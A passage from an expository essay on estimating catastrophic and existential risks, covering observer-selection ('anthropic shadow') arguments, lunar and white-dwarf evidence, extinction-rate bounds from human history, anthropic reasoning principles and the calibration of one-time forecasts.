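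### Records that do not depend on our survival

A civil register corrects the bias in a sample of centenarians. For natural hazards, a record serves the same purpose if scientists could still read it had the disaster happened, or if it covers the disaster's causes instead of its effects.

For impacts, astronomers can directly count near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. A count of objects now in orbit doesn't depend on whether Earth was lucky in the past. Ćirković and colleagues accept that these searches now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard. Their one reservation is that telescopes may have missed a population of large, dark objects.

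The Moon's craters are a second record of impacts. The Moon is exposed to the same stream of asteroids as Earth, it has little erosion, and an impact there would not have stopped humans from evolving. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought this record had little practical use, because nobody could accurately date a large set of lunar craters and because most of the big ones formed during an unusual period about four billion years ago.

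Nine years later, Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, used the rocks around 111 lunar craters to estimate the craters' ages. The craters were at least 10 km wide and mostly less than a billion years old. A large impact throws up rocks that stay warm through the lunar night while the soil around them cools. Tiny meteorites and daily temperature changes gradually break these rocks down, so older craters have fewer warm rocks around them. The team calibrated the method on nine craters of known age, using measurements from a NASA spacecraft orbiting the Moon.

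Mazrouei and colleagues then compared the Moon's record with 38 craters on Earth at least 20 km wide. The two sets had similar distributions of size and age. In both, the rate of impacts seemed to rise about 290 million years ago, by a factor of 2.6 in the combined data. Geologists had usually blamed erosion for the shortage of older craters on Earth, but the team concluded that the shortage, back to about 650 million years ago, arose because fewer objects had struck. Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019) argue in *Comment on “Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic”* that the apparent increase on Earth has another explanation.

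The study tested for erosion, but a strong observation selection effect should also have made the two records differ. Their match is therefore some evidence against a large distortion from either source. It is much weaker evidence about the largest impacts, the ones selection would hide, because the Moon has few recent craters of that size.

Observations of other planetary systems could also show whether Earth has been unusually lucky. Ćirković describes the nearby star Tau Ceti, whose debris disc may contain about ten times as much comet and asteroid material as the comparable region of our solar system, although the star seems to be about twice as old as the Sun. Any Earth-like planet there has probably had a much more violent history than ours. One system can't establish an average, so the comparison would require observations of many.

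### Stars and the safety of particle colliders

Physicists have used the same approach to judge the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva. Before it started up, some people feared its collisions might create microscopic black holes that would swallow Earth. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, already cause collisions at least as energetic. They calculated that these natural collisions have been equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes on Earth, about a billion on the Sun, and about 10^31 across the visible universe.

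Ćirković and colleagues give no weight to the part of this argument that relies on the solar system's survival, because nobody would be here to notice if a cosmic ray had destroyed Earth or the Sun. Their objection doesn't apply to distant stars, since a black hole could have consumed any of them without harming us.

Evidence from distant stars raises a physical difficulty instead. Cosmic rays strike stars at enormous speed, so a black hole made in the collision might fly straight through the star, whereas one made in the LHC would tend to move slowly and could settle inside Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore considered very dense stars, which would stop such a black hole. If black holes of this kind could consume Earth in a time that is short by natural standards, they would consume white dwarfs (the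 dense remains of stars like the Sun) much faster, yet some known white dwarfs have lasted for billions of years.

Neutron stars are even denser, but they provide less conclusive evidence. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the collider, explains that their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays so much that the collisions fall below LHC energies. Many white dwarfs are unsuitable for a similar reason, or because they are not dense enough. Giddings and Mangano identified eight with the right mass, magnetic field and age.

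Eight stars are a large enough sample, even compared with a figure like 10^31, because cosmic rays would have made many black holes in every such star. If these black holes were dangerous, none of the eight should still exist. The argument is also only a backup, because Ellis and colleagues expect that any microscopic black hole would evaporate before it reached the walls of the detector.

### Earth's late formation

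Even distant stars provide no record of one feared disaster. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form and expand at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Astronomers could never see a region destroyed this way, because the light from the destruction would arrive with the bubble. Ellis and colleagues infer from the universe's continued existence that cosmic rays don't create such bubbles, but observers could only find themselves in a region that no bubble had reached.

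In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look for evidence that avoids this problem. They argue that Earth's survival doesn't seem to rule out even vacuum decay every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, since ours could be one of the rare regions that escaped. But if catastrophes were frequent, nearly all planets with observers would have formed early.

In a simplified example, half of all habitable planets form five billion years after the Big Bang and half form nine billion years after it, and observers take equally long to evolve on both. If a catastrophe sterilises each region once every billion years on average, a late planet can produce observers only if its region survives an extra four billion years. The chance of that is e^(−4), or about one in 55, so only about 2% of planets with observers would be late ones. If the average interval is ten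 billion years, the share rises to about 40%.

Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. Tegmark and Bostrom took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time and multiplied it by the chance that a region would survive that long. For each average interval between catastrophes, they calculated how often an observer's planet would have formed as late as Earth or later. The answer doesn't depend on how long observers usually take to evolve, which nobody knows, because the delay reduces the number of early and late planets with observers in the same proportion.

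Tegmark and Bostrom found that the average interval between such catastrophes is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, more than 1.6 billion at 99%, and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. The last figure means that if the interval were any shorter, fewer than one observer in a thousand would be on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They therefore put the yearly chance of such a catastrophe below about one in a billion.

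This bound comes from the age of a single planet and treats Earth as a random draw from all planets with observers. It also assumes observers take about as long to evolve on late planets as on early ones. If late planets were better suited to life in a way the planet-formation estimate omits, Earth's late formation would be weaker evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom think more careful calculations could change the numbers somewhat, but the rate would still be tiny by human standards. Even if the bound should be a hundred times higher, the yearly chance would still be below one in ten million.

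They also conclude that if natural events destroy a region less than once in a billion years, particle accelerators add a risk of less than one in a trillion a year. This calculation uses an earlier safety report on a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which estimated that natural collisions would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times as often as the collider would.

### Two hundred thousand years of *Homo sapiens*

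Tegmark and Bostrom consider events that sterilise a planet, but less drastic events could also drive humans extinct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to bound the chance of human extinction from all natural causes together, including those nobody has thought of.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start by ignoring selection. If the yearly extinction rate is *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about 10% at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million at 1 in 14,000. Much lower rates make survival nearly certain. The researchers therefore conclude with modest confidence that the rate is below 1 in 87,000, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three is the same calculation with the cut-off for the probability of survival set at one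 in twenty.

The bounds become tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Bound at a likelihood of 1 in 10 | Bound at a likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, from fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, from an older fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
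| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

The last row relies on the assumption that earlier human species faced about the same natural risk as we do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues base their main conclusions on the first row, which gives the most cautious bounds.

They then ask how selection could spoil the result. Early humans could not date fossils or estimate extinction rates. If it takes a long time to develop language, writing and science, everyone who is able to ask the question will find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world is. To measure the effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate how likely a 200,000-year record is among human species that last long enough to become observers. They do this for four models of how long the step to observerhood takes:

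- It happens by chance, at a constant rate. A single mutation that made complex language possible would be an example.
- It happens by chance, but becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population is growing.
- It requires several chance developments in sequence, such as tools, then culture, then language.
- It takes a fixed amount of time, with no element of chance.

In the constant-rate model, selection makes little difference. Even if the step is so improbable that it would normally take billions of years, the 1 in 87,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 51,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000.

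Even if becoming observers requires a very improbable step, the species that manage it under a high extinction rate are the ones that do so quickly. Suppose that extinction typically comes after a thousand years, while the step would take a million years on average. Most species die out first, and the few that succeed do so after about a thousand years on average, because hardly any last much longer. Their members would look back on roughly a thousand years of history, whereas we look back on 200,000, so our record is still strong evidence against a high extinction rate.

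Models with an increasing rate or several steps behave similarly, as long as an early success is possible. With two sequential steps and the same rates as in the last example, a typical observer would find a history of about two thousand years. The bias becomes serious only when the rate rises very steeply or there are many steps, because either makes an early success almost impossible.

The extreme case is a fixed waiting time, in which observers always take *τ* years to arise. The first *τ* years of the record would then look the same to observers at any extinction rate. Only the time since then is informative, so the likelihood becomes e^(−*μ*(*t* − *τ*)). A waiting time of 195,000 years leaves 5,000 informative years and loosens the 1 in 87,000 bound to about 1 in 2,200, while a waiting time of 200,000 years leaves no informative years.

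Whether selection matters here depends on whether human science could have arisen much earlier than it did. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it could. If the yearly extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 and observers needed exactly 200,000 years to emerge, our chance of surviving that long would be less than one in 200 million. Anyone who defends this picture has to accept that we were that lucky, and it is then hard to see why science could not, also by luck, have arisen within the first ten thousand years. That would be very unlikely, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it would be overconfident to put the chance below one in 200 million.

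They apply the same test to the models with steep increases or many steps. A sequence would need around 16 steps to make a 200,000-year history typical at an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000. The chance of completing it within ten thousand years would then be less than one in a trillion, which they find unrealistic.

Archaeological evidence suggests that the timetable was not fixed. Modern behaviour, such as symbolic art and advanced tools, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but traces of it in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years, a difference of more than 100,000 years between human groups. However, dating fossils takes far more scientific knowledge than making art and stone tools, so this evidence doesn't show how early science could have developed.

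Other species provide a better check, because no particular one of them had to survive for observers to exist. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction per species each year. Species in the human family typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Both figures are well within the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. For observer selection to have hidden a much higher natural risk, humans would have to be far more vulnerable to extinction than their relatives, even though they are more numerous and widespread than most mammals and eat a wider range of foods.

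The known rates of particular disasters are also consistent with the 1 in 87,000 bound, with the possible exception of large volcanic eruptions. A recent estimate puts eruptions of more than a thousand cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years. That rate would exceed the bound if every such eruption killed everyone, but the evidence from Toba suggests that they don't. The volcanic events that geologists link to mass extinctions are much larger and occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

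### Hazards our ancestors did not face

Both attempts to correct for selection have the same limit. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bound doesn't cover disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. It does cover particle accelerators, because the same kinds of collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history.

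Their bounds are still useful for judging natural hazards that modern life has made worse, such as new diseases, which can now spread around the world by plane. Anyone who thinks natural diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

Wholly new hazards have no such baseline. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to human extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their 1 in 14,000 bound. Both inputs are guesses, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is little more than a placeholder, but the example shows how easily a modern hazard could exceed all the natural ones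 combined.

Even B's rate of 0.1% a year is fourteen times the natural bound of 1 in 14,000. If the catastrophe the two assessors have in mind is extinction, and either of them is right, then at least 93% of the danger comes from hazards that modern conditions have created or made worse. Their disagreement must therefore be about those hazards. The record for nuclear weapons is about eighty years long, and the record for newer technologies is shorter. The Moon and white dwarfs can't provide a second record of these hazards.

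## Does the correction for survivorship stand up?

Modern hazards have no second record like the Moon's craters, so it matters whether people should correct their own record for having survived. Eighty years without a catastrophe favour Assessor B over Assessor A by 2 to 1, but if the catastrophe is one that would kill everyone, the correction would cancel that advantage.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the correction is a mistake. Thomas accepts that nobody can find a fatal catastrophe in their own past, but argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. On this view, the fact that we could not easily have had other evidence makes no difference in itself.

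### From a coin to a supervolcano

The argument concerns an imaginary Earth with one person in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano has a fixed chance of erupting, and each eruption has some chance of ending life for good. Jack, who lives many generations after the start, knows how deadly eruptions are but not how often they happen. He counts the eruptions in the geological record, none of which ended life. Thomas thinks that if the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency in the record.

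To defend this, Thomas starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes one feature at a time. Jacob wants to know how often a coin lands heads, and he gets 2 heads in 22 flips. The chance of that is 28% if the coin lands heads one time in eleven, and about 1 in 18,000 if the coin is fair. The result therefore favours the first hypothesis by about 5,000 to 1.

In the next case Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who barks 90% of the time when she sees heads, but today she never barks. If Jacob had not been watching, her silence would suggest that there were few heads, but he has already counted two. Gemma had a 1% chance of staying quiet through two heads whatever the coin's bias, so he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. If heads stand for eruptions and barks for fatal ones, Jacob has the same kind of record as Jack.

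In the third case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth's history and finds the same eruptions that Jack found. She would have been there to study it even if everyone on Earth had died. The main difference between Jill and Jacob is that eruptions affect how many people ever live, while coin flips normally do not. Thomas thinks this difference should not make Jill reason differently from Jacob, though some theories about observers imply that it should.

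The remaining difference between Jill and Jack is that each knows which of them they are. They can share all their other evidence, including Earth's full history and the fact that they both exist. Someone who had all the shared evidence but didn't know whether they were Jill or Jack would presumably give each possibility a 50% chance, however common eruptions were. They would therefore learn nothing about eruptions from finding out that they were Jack. So if Jill can trust the observed frequency, Jack can too.

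A defender of the correction could object that adding Jill changes the problem, because somebody now exists whatever the volcanoes do. If so, the value of Earth's rocks as evidence about Earth's volcanoes depends on whether anyone lives on Mars, which is hard to believe.

### One in two and one in eleven

In the main example from the 2010 paper by Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, so survivors find a frequency of about one in eleven. Thomas agrees with this figure but denies that survivors should multiply it by 5.5 to get the real probability. The following statements are both true if the record is long:

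- If the true chance is one in two, survivors will probably find a frequency close to one in eleven.
- If survivors find a frequency of one in eleven, the true chance is probably close to one in eleven.

The two claims are compatible because the first assumes we know the true chance, while the second assumes we know the record. Suppose Jack originally thought a one-in-two chance of an eruption per generation was as likely as a one-in-eleven chance, and he now finds 2 eruptions in 22 generations. We can imagine ten million histories of Earth for each chance.

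| | True chance 1 in 2 | True chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | 10 million | 10 million |
| Histories with people still alive after 22 generations | about 19 | about 1.5 million |
| Of those, histories with exactly two eruptions | about 5.5 | about 28,000 |

If the true chance is one in two, 28% of the histories with survivors have exactly two eruptions. If it is one in eleven, only 1.9% do, because most surviving populations have seen no eruptions. Given survival, two eruptions are therefore evidence for the higher chance, by about 15 to 1. But survival itself is evidence for the lower chance, by about 79,000 to 1. Combined, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 5,000 to 1, exactly as with Jacob's coin.

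Thomas says that the 2010 argument neglects the base rate, which is how probable a hypothesis was before the latest evidence. In the standard example, doctors are 99.9% sure that a patient has a disease, and she then tests negative on a test that misses only 1% of cases. The negative result is strong evidence that she is well, but the doctors should still be about 91% sure that she is ill. Similarly, someone who knows only that life has survived for many generations should already think eruptions are rare. Learning that there were two eruptions raises the estimate, but only from that low starting point. A longer record strengthens both pieces of evidence, so it doesn't strengthen the case for the correction.

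The calculation in the 2010 paper is still correct. If the true chance were fixed at one in two and history were repeated many times, the frequencies that survivors observed would average less than a fifth of that chance. A statistician could reasonably call that a bias. But Jack faces a different question, because he doesn't know the true chance and must infer it from a single history.

The disagreement is sharpest when every eruption is fatal. Jack can then be sure that there were no eruptions in his past without examining any rocks. Ćirković and colleagues think that survivors should have no confidence in an estimate based on such a record. Thomas compares the record to a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row. We should be confident that heads is very unlikely, although an estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, because a probability can't be lower than zero.

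### The two corrected bounds

Thomas makes the same charge against the two papers that tried to bound natural risks while allowing for selection.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became able to study their own past before going extinct, and asked what the length of our history adds to that. If this ability always takes 200,000 years to develop, the length adds nothing. But surviving those 200,000 years is itself evidence about the extinction rate. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, fewer than one in a million species would survive that long, while at 1 in 100 million, 99.8% would. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by more than a million to one, as much as in the uncorrected calculation.

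The same thing happens in their other models. Thomas writes the likelihood of all our evidence as two factors multiplied together:

(chance of lasting until now) × (chance of having become observers by now, given that we lasted)

Only the first factor depends on the extinction rate, so the second cancels when we compare two rates. On this analysis, we don't need to loosen the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year, whatever the timetable of human development.

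Tegmark and Bostrom took it as given that observers evolved on Earth before any catastrophe sterilised our region of space, and used only the fact that Earth formed late. Thomas would instead count all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as free of such catastrophes. If the average interval between catastrophes is *τ* billion years, the chance of none occurring in that time is e^(−13.7/*τ*). Setting this to 5% gives an interval of about 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion at the same confidence level.

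If Thomas is right, both papers reached safe conclusions but used longer arguments than they needed. If the correction is valid, their published bounds still stand. The dispute matters more for hazards whose frequency scientists estimate directly from Earth's past, such as very large eruptions.

### Is our existence evidence?

The most direct reply to Thomas is that we must take our existence as given, because nobody could observe their own non-existence. Jack would then have to ignore the 79,000 to 1 and keep only the 15 to 1 in favour of frequent eruptions.

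*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) tested this idea with a thought experiment two years before Thomas published. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You survive the first round and must play a second, with either the same gun or the other one. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while a player who plans to switch has a chance of about 1 in 1,000, because switching guarantees one turn with the dangerous gun. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

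Crisford admits that this doesn't prove that taking existence as given is wrong as a theory of probability. But it does show that the theory is a terrible guide for making decisions, and we estimate these risks mainly to decide what to do.

Commenting on Crisford's post, Jonas Moss initially defended the correction. Moss distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which takes in only histories with observers. Moss argued that someone with the worm's-eye view should use probabilities that already assume they exist. As an analogy, Moss imagined worlds being drawn at random until one has no fatal catastrophe, and someone outside the universe being shown only that world. The viewer would learn nothing from the lack of a fatal catastrophe.

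That is correct for the viewer, but the procedure guarantees that the viewer will see a surviving world. Crisford replied that nothing comparable guaranteed our existence, especially if there is only one world. Moss later withdrew the defence and conceded that it seems incoherent to assume one's existence when learning from the past but not when deciding what to do next.

Philosophers still disagree about the general question of whether existence counts as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which concerns the origin of life and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, accepts that nobody should expect to observe a lifeless world. It argues that this does not explain why there is a world with observers at all, but acknowledges that its case depends on rejecting the opposite view. There seems to be no published defence of the 2010 correction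 that responds to Thomas.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

A more sophisticated defence of the correction would use a general theory of how to reason from one's own existence. Bostrom's definitions of the two main candidates are standard.

The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some set, called the observer class. Bostrom argues in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science* that cosmologists already rely on something like it. In a large enough universe, every possible observation will be made by some observer, even if only by a fluke, so a theory predicts what we should see only if we assume that we are fairly typical.

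The self-indication assumption is that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses that imply more observers. Its best-known drawback is that it seems presumptuous. If two theories of the universe fitted all the physical evidence equally well, but one implied a trillion times as many observers, someone who accepted the assumption would be almost certain of the theory with more observers without doing any experiment.

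*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) uses a prison to show why learning a fact about yourself can support a different conclusion from learning it about someone picked at random. The prison has a small block with two cells and a large block with six, with one prisoner in each cell. You are a prisoner, and you learn that your cell is number 2 in its block. Each block has one such cell, so the chance that you are in the small block is 50%. If somebody outside instead picks a block at random, then picks a prisoner at random from that block, the chance of picking the prisoner in cell 2 is one in two for the small block and one in six for the large one. Finding that the prisoner's cell is number 2 therefore makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of the small block.

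Under self-indication, every possible observer counts equally, so a world with more observers gets more weight. This is how the prisoner reasons about the blocks. Under self-sampling, one world becomes real first and you then get a random place in it, which is how the outsider reasons. Self-sampling can therefore lead to the doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably die out fairly soon, because otherwise it would be surprising to find ourselves so early in its history. Garisto argues against using self-indication as a general rule, because the right answer depends on how the observer was selected.

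The doomsday argument also casts doubt on the step from Jacob's coin to Jill's volcanoes. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the world will contain ten people or a hundred. Somebody who doesn't yet know who they are gives each outcome a 50% chance. They then learn that they are Jacob. If self-sampling is right, being Jacob was ten times as likely in the smaller world, so they should now be 91% sure that the world will contain only ten people, and their belief can no longer match the coin's known chance.

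Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, when they know who they are. In the bizarre situation of not knowing who, where or when one is, Thomas would "let the chips fall where they may". Ordinary reasoning about coins should not depend on how many people will live as a result of a flip. Under self-indication, somebody who doesn't yet know who they are is 91% sure that the world contains a hundred people. Learning that they are Jacob lowers this to 50%, which matches the known chance in the situation Thomas cares about.

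Thomas's principle is the most disputable part of the argument, but it is reasonable. People who reject it have to assign something other than a 50% chance of heads to a coin they know is fair if enough future lives depend on the toss.

The example of A and B shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill everyone on a planet, and that either A's yearly rate or B's applies to every inhabited planet. Each planet goes through eighty years of danger, and we find ourselves alive at the end. The table gives the resulting odds between A and B.

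| How we treat our existence | What eighty clean years favour |
|---|---|
| We take it as given | Neither |
| Ordinary updating, as Thomas recommends | B by 2.1 to 1 |
| Self-indication | B by 2.1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling with one planet, counting people up to our own time | B by 2.1 to 1 |
| Self-sampling with many planets, counting only people at our stage of history | Neither |
| Self-sampling with many planets, also counting an equal number of people from before the danger | B by 1.6 to 1 |
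| Self-sampling with many planets, counting everyone from the start of the danger onwards, including future people | A by 4.9 to 1 |

When there is only one planet, self-sampling gives the same result as ordinary updating, because the histories that remain possible all contain the same number of people up to now. With many planets, some will survive at either rate. If we count only people whose planets have reached our stage, everyone we count has a clean record whichever rate is true, so the anthropic shadow applies again and a clean record is not evidence about the rate.

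Crisford reached the same conclusion by a general argument. The correction holds only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and the observer class contains only those who live at the same point in history as we do. There may well be that many planets, but restricting the observer class in this way is arbitrary, and it is unclear what "the same point" would mean on other planets. It could be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language.

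Bostrom himself has said that conclusions from anthropic reasoning are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on the choice of observer class. He uses that test to reject the doomsday argument, which requires a very inclusive class. Crisford points out that the anthropic shadow also fails the test, since it requires a very exclusive class.

The last row of the table favours A because of how early we live, not because of missing catastrophes. The clean record still favours B by 2.1 to 1 in that row. But civilisations last ten times as long on average at B's rate, so a smaller share of all observers live as early as we do. That multiplies the odds by ten in favour of A. People who accept the doomsday argument should be more worried about extinction than the record alone suggests, but adjusting the frequency of past disasters can't justify the extra worry.

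Some newer work suggests that the observer class matters less than it seems to. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose that a reasoner should use two facts together, that somebody with exactly her memories exists and that she is that person rather than another observer. In their example, Alice was born in Wales, has spent her whole life in a jail cell and knows nothing about the populations of countries. At first she thinks there is a 50% chance that Wales has more people than the United States. If she starts by treating every possible ratio between the two populations as equally likely, her Welsh birth should raise that chance to 75%. They argue that she will reach the same answer if she counts herself as a random person from the whole of the United Kingdom and North America, provided she breaks down the larger population correctly.

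They claim that the choice of reference class never affects substantive conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. So far they have given only intuitive arguments, and they plan to develop the theory formally later. If they are right, the class that brings back the anthropic shadow is probably too small, since it leaves out everyone who lived before the outcome was known.

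### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Much of this dispute is irrelevant to disasters that kill only some people. Someone who accepts self-sampling with many planets and the narrow observer class will think their own record is more likely to come from a planet with more people, so they will expect it to tend to understate disasters that reduce the population.

Say an event has probability *P* in some period, and that it kills a share *d* of the population, which never recovers. For every thousand people on a planet that escaped the event, there are 1,000 × (1 − *d*) on a planet that did not. Among all the people alive afterwards, the proportion with the event in their past is

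*P*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Pd*)

Dividing *P* by this proportion gives the factor by which their record understates the risk:

(1 − *Pd*) / (1 − *d*)

This is the formula from the 2010 paper, with the share of people who survive in place of the chance that humanity survives. Its value is at most 1/(1 − *d*). The distortion is smaller if the population recovers.

An event that kills 10% of people, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, can therefore distort the record by a factor of at most 1.11. For the 1918 influenza, the limit is 1.06, even if it killed 6% of people, the higher estimate. If a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, an estimate of 1% a year based on past frequency might have to rise to 2%. That is still within the range Hellman allows for his own figure.

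The table shows the limit for different death tolls, and how strongly eighty years without a catastrophe would favour B over A for someone who makes this correction.

| Share of people killed | Largest possible distortion | Odds in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 to 1 |

When the death toll is uncertain, *d* is the average share killed. If an event usually kills 10% of people but kills everyone one time in a thousand, the limit rises only from 1.111 to 1.112. So a small chance of extinction doesn't make the record of nuclear crises or pandemics unreliable. Ordinary updating needs no correction in any of these cases.

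### Ordinary survivorship bias

None of this casts doubt on ordinary survivorship bias. Interviewing centenarians is still a bad way to find out how many people die in their eighties. Whether there is a bias depends on how the sample was chosen, and Thomas gives two examples of how a small change in the method can matter.

In the first, Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She learns almost nothing about smaller fish from this catch, because they would have slipped through. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is strong evidence that there are no small ones. Sarah could not have caught a small fish in either version, but only in the second is the size of the holes connected with the size of the fish.

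In the second, David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that the diet is healthy, since he could probably have found ten such people even if it were quite harmful. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had lived to 100, that would be very good evidence for the diet.

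If only one planet is relevant, nobody searched through many planets to find a surviving one and show it to us. Human history is then more like the version of David's study in which he chose people when they were young, except that those who died can't report the result. The argument from Jack and Jill is meant to show that this exception makes no difference. Moss's imaginary viewer, who keeps drawing worlds until a surviving one turns up, is like David when he searches for centenarians.

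Ordinary filters affect evidence about catastrophes. Erosion removes old impact craters. A historian who studies only states that still exist will underestimate how often states collapse, and an assessor who studies only released AI models will miss any that developers withheld as too dangerous. In each case, the remedy is to find out what the filter removed, and people have survived to investigate.

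## Can a probability for a one-time event be shown right or wrong?

Even if survivors can take their record at face value, it only mildly favours Assessor B's 0.1% a year over Assessor A's 1%, and it doesn't show that either number is right. It isn't obvious what could show that, or what it would mean for the probability of a one-time event to be right.

### Calibration needs a set of forecasts

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines any finite set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happened. Forecasts of 90%, 60% and 50% add up to 2, so they are calibrated if exactly two of the three events happened.

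With a single forecast, the sum is the forecast and the number of events is 0 or 1. Only a forecast of 0% or 100% can match, so a sensible forecast of 30% fails whatever happens. Giving a range doesn't help much. Höltgen's version for ranges requires the number of events to lie between the sum of the low ends and the sum of the high ends. For a single event, the only range certain to pass is 0 to 100%, which is useless. Hellman's range for nuclear war, 0.3 to 3% a year, fails in any given year whether or not there is a war.

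The test becomes informative with more forecasts. If someone's probabilities are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a large population of questions, then by Höltgen's formula, fewer than 0.4% of possible 500-question samples would show an average error smaller than 5 points. But nobody can collect 500 forecasts of existential catastrophe whose outcomes are known. Even a good result would not show that the forecasts are useful, because a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

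### The frequentist answer

The mathematician Richard von Mises, who developed a strict form of frequentism in the early twentieth century, thought that single events have no probabilities. On his view, a probability belongs to a "collective", a long series of similar observations in which the frequency of some result settles at a stable value. If about 1.1% of insured men aged 40 die within a year, that figure describes the group. Von Mises thought it was meaningless to speak of one man's probability of dying.

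On this view "the probability of extinction by 2100" is also meaningless, and A and B are not really disagreeing about anything. Treating each year as a separate observation doesn't give the phrase a meaning, because the series ends the first time extinction happens, so its frequency can't settle on a value.

This view is consistent but hard to use when making decisions. A patient deciding whether to have an operation wants to know their own chances, and governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters that have not happened. Most people therefore want some way to infer the probability of a single case from group frequencies.

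### The reference class problem

The obvious way to check a probability for a one-time event is to use the frequency in a reference class, but every event belongs to many classes. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) uses the example of whether John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to 61. Survival rates differ among Englishmen, 50-year-olds and people with tuberculosis. Narrowing the class to people who share all of Smith's features leaves only Smith.

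An event that looks unique can fit several plausible reference classes. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had done. Tetlock thought a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The essay argues that extinction caused by AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit would have. People have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species and with earlier global transformations such as the industrial revolution.

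These two classes give very different numbers, though neither calculation contains an arithmetical mistake. At the highest mammal extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, a species has about a 0.018% chance of dying out in a century. Applying Laplace's rule of succession to two global transformations that humanity survived, agriculture and industry, gives a one in four chance that the next one will be fatal. If the next one comes this century, the second estimate is about 1,400 times the first.

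Hájek argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, and that all probabilities are really conditional. Smith's reaching 61 has a probability only given some description of him, such as that he is an Englishman of 50 with tuberculosis. Höltgen thinks that even a description doesn't fix the number, since two mortality tables can give different figures for people who fit it.

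### Propensities and degrees of belief

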